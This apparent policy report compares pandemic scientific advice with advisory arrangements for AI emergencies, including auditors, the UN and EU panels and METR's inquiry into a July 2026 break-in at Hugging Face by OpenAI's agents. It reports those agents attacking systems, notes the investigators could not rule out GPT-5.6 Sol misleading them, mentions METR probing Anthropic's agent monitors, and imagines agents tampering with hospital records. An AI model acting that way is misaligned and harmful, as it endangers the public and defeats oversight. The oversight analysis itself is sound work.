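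### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are part of a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

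That order matters because an auditor checks and reports whether a company has met a standard. Until the standards exist, auditors can check whether a company has followed its own policies, but those may be weak.

An adviser, unlike an auditor, explains what the evidence means for somebody else's decision. After the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor could have checked OpenAI's records to establish whether the agents' test environment was as isolated as the company's rules required. A government's advisers would have had to consider whether agents at other companies might do the same, and what restrictions on testing would achieve. An auditor who has seen one company's files, and must keep them confidential, can say little about those questions.

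Advisers also face pressure from ministers, who can stop inviting them if their advice is unwelcome, whereas auditors face it from the companies they audit, which can replace them over an unwelcome report. Governments license financial auditors and set rules for their work to address this problem, but the equivalent rules for AI are still being developed. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what qualifications and independence outside evaluators of the riskiest models should have.

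Auditors could learn things that no advisory panel can, because a company can give the auditor it hires access to its internal records. Governments would benefit most if auditors had to report serious findings to them.

### Which functions are missing

The table compares the five public bodies. It leaves out the auditors, who work for companies.

| | Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel | UK institute | US center |
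|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The UK chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission, after an open call | Civil service | Commerce Department |
| Removal | No well-known procedure | No procedure in the resolution | Commission, on stated grounds | Employment rules | Employment rules |
| Interests | Company staff can review drafts but do not control the text | Members disclose them, but the July report did not publish them | Published, and company employees cannot join | Civil service rules | Federal ethics rules |
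| Output | Roughly yearly reports, with updates | Yearly report and briefs | Advice, opinions and alerts | Tests and research, partly public | Tests, guidance and research, partly public |
| Can it start work unasked? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within ministers' priorities | Yes, within the department's priorities |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can ask the Commission to request information | Access by agreement | Access by agreement |
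| Who must respond? | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office, to an alert | Nobody | Nobody |

Periodic assessment is the best-covered function, with two international bodies reviewing much the same research. Testing is also well established in the UK and the US, though it depends on companies' cooperation.

No existing body has the specific job of advising a head of government during an AI incident. The AI Security Institute could brief British ministers within hours, and the EU panel can hold special meetings, as it did in October. But neither has a published procedure for combining technical, economic and security advice during an incident. The UN panel describes itself as an early-warning system, yet it has no right to see companies' incident reports and mostly assesses existing research.

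Existing bodies also have limited ability to investigate independently. The EU can demand information, although its power over unreleased models is in doubt. An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as how much computing power they have used and how their models performed in tests. The UK and US institutes can ask to examine an incident, but the developer can refuse.

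Several governments want an international body to fill part of this gap. Finland and Norway have proposed one to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed their initiative (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The EU backs the Finnish and Norwegian plan, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, opposes international regulation. Without American support, such a body could collect information from its members and from willing companies, but would probably depend on the US government's goodwill for much of the rest.

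## How far the pandemic lessons carry over to an AI emergency

An AI emergency could unfold over months, if AI improves so quickly that laws and plans go out of date, or within days, if a single system does great damage. Advisers need very different arrangements for the two cases, and most published proposals address only one of them.

### What people have proposed

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the broadest case for preparing now. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, about issues such as new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that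 use AI to hold power, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts about a century's worth of progress in a decade once AI can do much of human researchers' work, even if AI does not improve its own software and computing power soon stops growing. At that pace, ten years' worth of ordinary change would happen during a one-year inquiry. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments will not always be able to leave the hard questions to wiser AI systems later. Their paper makes a strong case for preparing early if AI progress is anywhere near that fast, but it does not cover who should advise a prime minister on the first night of an incident.

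Other proposals followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, wanted AI companies to log all such incidents and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. In a Brennan Center for Justice paper, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) proposed that the government examine systemic failures to inform regulation.

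Congress was slow to get answers. Senators from both parties were still asking OpenAI for information in September (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, 11 weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

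### Government staff instead of panels

The pandemic strongly supports the main alternative to an expert panel, which is more expertise inside government. A committee can only interpret data that somebody has collected. In March 2020, the shortage of tests and hospital records misled SAGE more than any fault in its meetings did. Vallance's comparison of public health science with an army also applies to AI, because a government has to train people to examine unfamiliar models before it needs them. Permanent staff can hold security clearances, work night shifts and get to know companies' systems in advance.

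That last task takes time. In March 2026, METR published an account of a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. A professor who attends a meeting every few months will not learn as much. But METR is a charity-funded organisation, so a government could also buy this experience from outside.

Government staff also have weaknesses. AI companies can usually pay them more, and ministers set their priorities. They may find it awkward to report that their department's policy contributed to an incident. These are reasons to have outsiders check their work, but outsiders would have little to check if the government had no staff or data.

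Another objection is that a panel may lend cover to decisions already made. British ministers deflected criticism by saying they were "following the science", and Kennedy appointed a vaccine committee more likely to recommend what his department wanted. An AI company can gain cover too. The company OpenAI can truthfully say that independent researchers investigated the July incident, but the agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned remedies were adequate. The researchers stated these limits clearly, but people who saw only the headlines could easily have assumed that the investigation covered everything.

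Abolishing panels would not solve this problem, since a minister without one can still quote a professor who agrees with them. To distinguish real advice from cover for a decision already made, it helps to know whether the minister or company asked before deciding and whether the experts were free to disagree in public. Outside reviewers do sometimes disagree. In May 2026, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

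### When a company holds the evidence

During the pandemic, hospitals and public laboratories held much of the evidence. SAGE's modellers received it late, but the hospitals had no commercial reason to withhold it. After an AI incident, the company whose system did the damage usually has the best records of what happened, and it may be facing a lawsuit, which gives it good reason to be careful about what it hands over. The day before the Senate hearing, a campaign group sued OpenAI over the break-in, as Liu reports. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

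Vaccine trials are a closer parallel than hospital data. Pfizer held the results of its trial but could not sell the vaccine in the United States without giving the FDA detailed records to reanalyse. British and American testing institutes have no such leverage over AI developers and rely on agreements with them for access.

The July investigation is the best evidence of what outside experts can do under a voluntary agreement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' access in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and began work at its offices that evening.

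The first visit was meant to last two days. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they published their report on 26 August after six days on site. At first they had about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 records, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had communicated with one another. The investigators significantly expanded and revised their report as the data improved. A committee that had to advise in the first few days would have had only the earlier, narrower selection.

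OpenAI was generous with its staff's time, and the investigators spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use, or retrieve data themselves from the company's systems. They agreed to answer seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report.

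Wijk and colleagues were not paid, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Their unusually candid account shows that investigators who depend on a company's invitation can feel much the same pressure as advisers whom a minister can dismiss.

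Companies may agree to more before an incident than after one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their own internal agents, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A government could likewise settle in advance which records a developer will hand over in an emergency, how soon, and what the people who read them may publish.

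### Advisers with a stake

SAGE's leading epidemiologists mostly worked at universities, but many of the people who best understand the most advanced AI models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another witness at the Senate hearing, had worked at OpenAI and said that he resigned partly because he was losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. A former employee may know things that no other adviser does, but may also resent the company, feel loyal to it or own shares in it.

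Advisers' shareholdings matter more once a company is publicly traded, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic now is. An adviser could learn something in an emergency meeting that would move the share price the next morning. A government would need to ask about shares and options in advance, ban participants from trading, and decide which conflicts prevent someone from helping to draft the advice.

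Organisations outside the industry have ties too. METR relies on donations, and AI companies give it free access to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its funders. These ties don't make METR's findings wrong, but a minister who consults both organisations should know about the funding.

### When there may be no central view

AI experts disagree about the future far more widely than SAGE's modellers did about the epidemic. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the former OpenAI forecaster guesses there is about a 50 per cent chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. The writer Ramez Naam thinks influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, METR's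 tests implied task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Some of the disagreement exists because few people have seen the evidence. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026). Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A company's internal data can surprise specialists like these, so advisers may disagree less if their government lets them see such data.

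Better access will not settle every question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates whether AI will soon automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating, two questions that people often conflate. METR's findings moved him strongly towards yes on the first but only moderately on the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. An advisory group could do the same in its minutes, recording any agreement on how fast AI is improving now separately from any disagreement about what happens next, along with the evidence that would resolve that disagreement.

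Many emergency decisions do not depend on a long-range forecast. SAGE could advise on closing schools without knowing when the pandemic would end. Experts whose estimates of when research will be automated differ by decades may still agree that a hospital should disconnect a computer immediately.

Where ministers do need a forecast, a range is more useful than a single date. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. She gave a 60 per cent chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But in November METR measured up to 27 hours for public models, close to her original estimate of 24. METR had by then added harder tasks, so the comparison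 is rough.

### Stronger reasons for secrecy

Hallett's exceptions for national security and commercial confidentiality could cover most of the evidence in an AI emergency, because records of an AI incident may describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit and methods that a competitor could copy. SAGE's papers on hospital admissions contained little of use to either.

Commercial secrecy has already limited what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Withholding the evidence serves Anthropic, but it also has some public value if faster progress is itself the danger. Without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important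 questions about AI.

METR secured a useful safeguard, the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of SAGE's minutes had no such guide to missing dissent. A government could disclose removals from its own emergency advice in the same way, and let a small committee of legislators read the full version in private. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

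### Advice written with AI

AI tools could shorten some of the stages that delayed SAGE. The July investigators had far more text than they could read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to search and summarise it. Wijk and colleagues thought that without AI the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

The tools also made mistakes that were hard to catch. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they found no specific lie. Using another developer's model would avoid that conflict of interest, but two models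 with similar training may make similar mistakes.

AI is most useful to advisers for work they can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses may not last, but for now people need to choose the questions and decide which findings matter.

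### How quickly advice goes out of date

AI's general progress is rapid but much slower than an epidemic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The growth formula used for the epidemic gives a yearly factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

For a two-day delay, the factor is 2^(2/110) ≈ 1.013, an increase of about 1 per cent.

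| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Longest delay that Medley attributed to SAGE's consensus method | 1% |
| 44 days | End of the July attack to the investigators' report | 32% |
| 70 days | End of the attack to the UN panel's brief | 56% |
| 88 days | End of the attack to the EU panel's special meeting | 75% |
| 1 year | One annual report to the next | About tenfold |

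The length of tasks that AI can complete takes about 73 days to grow by 60 per cent, which is as much as COVID-19 cases grew in two days in March 2020. By this measure, the UN panel's ten-week wait mattered about as much as two days did for SAGE.

An annual report can be even further behind than the table suggests. If its evidence cutoff is three months before publication, a minister who reads it just before the next edition is using evidence that is 15 months old, and task lengths have grown about 18-fold since then. With an update every three months, the growth between editions is only about 1.8-fold.

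The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, recalculated it in several ways and found that it moved by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change would put the factor by which task lengths grow each year between about 8 and 13. The task lengths themselves are less certain, and one kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

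A tenfold increase in task length is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam's comparison also suggests that progress on tests overstates progress in ordinary work. A model that can handle tasks ten times longer is also not necessarily ten times more dangerous.

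A body advising on general progress can take two days to agree on its wording without losing much. Even a month spent on a better account of the evidence means a loss of only about 21 per cent. The body should worry more about the time between reports.

In a sudden incident, the damage can grow far faster than AI's abilities. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, or nearly five a minute. In that time, METR's trend would have risen by less than 2 per cent. Even if a two-day consensus process had begun with the first action, it would have finished when the attack was nearly over. It could not have begun that early, because OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

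### An imaginary incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company runs the appointment systems of 40 English hospitals. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, its engineers discover intruders altering patients' records at three of the hospitals. The number of affected hospitals doubles every six hours, so the intruders will reach all 40 by about 6.30 on Tuesday morning.

The company calls the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. The centre's staff suspect AI agents because the intruders work so fast, and they call the AI Security Institute. There is no published procedure for the next step, so someone has to think of telling the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. An official does so at noon, and the adviser calls a precautionary meeting of SAGE for 6 p.m.

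The secretariat invites staff from both agencies, a doctor who knows hospital record systems and three academics. One academic owns shares in an AI developer, so the chair lets her answer questions but not help draft the advice. Another has no security clearance and sees only a summary. The appointments company wants help and has handed over all its records. The group has nothing from the AI's developer because nobody knows which company developed it.

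SAGE can say with high confidence how fast the intrusion is spreading, but its experts disagree about whether disconnecting the remaining hospitals would protect them. One puts the chance at 20 per cent and another at 70. Ministers meet in COBR at 8 p.m., when the agents have reached 12 hospitals. The adviser gives them both figures in person and does not try to settle the argument. Ministers judge that disconnection would do about a tenth as much harm as losing control of the records. It is therefore worth trying if its chance of success is above 10 per cent, and both estimates are higher.

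The health secretary asks the hospitals to disconnect, and they finish by 10 p.m. By then the agents have reached 15 hospitals, and the other 25 are safe if the more optimistic expert is right. If ministers had waited two days for an agreed paper, the agents would have reached all 40.

At 10 a.m. on Tuesday an American developer realises that the agents are its own, much sooner than OpenAI did in July. Ministers want to know whether other copies of the model are doing the same elsewhere. They can ask the developer to shut it down, but its chief executive decides unless the US government intervenes, as it did with two Anthropic models in June. The EU's scientific panel could send a qualified alert, but the AI Office would have two weeks to assess it.

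The developer offers to show 200 activity records to named experts in its London office, on condition that they publish nothing without its approval. Two civil servants from the AI Security Institute sign the agreement. An academic refuses, so remains free to criticise the company but cannot see the records. Negotiating these terms takes most of Tuesday, a delay that an agreement signed in advance would have avoided. Because the developer chose the records, SAGE has low confidence in any explanation based on them.

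Overnight, the institute's staff use a model from a different developer to analyse the records, which produces 1,000 findings. They check 50 at random and find no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, or about 60 false findings. On Wednesday they check by hand every finding that the advice depends on.

SAGE meets again that evening and agrees on a one-page statement. The group has high confidence that disconnecting the hospitals stopped the spread, and low confidence about why the agents attacked. The statement includes one participant's view that other companies' agents could soon do the same, with the reasons for it. Ministers publish the statement at 8 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the discovery and before American stock markets open, along with a list of what they have withheld.

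They must also decide whether to let the hospitals reconnect. Health officials can estimate the harm from another day of cancelled appointments, and the security agencies can say whether they have closed the route the agents used, but nobody can yet explain why the agents attacked. After reaching their agreement with OpenAI, the July investigators took four weeks to publish even preliminary answers to seven narrow questions, and the hospitals cannot stay disconnected that long.
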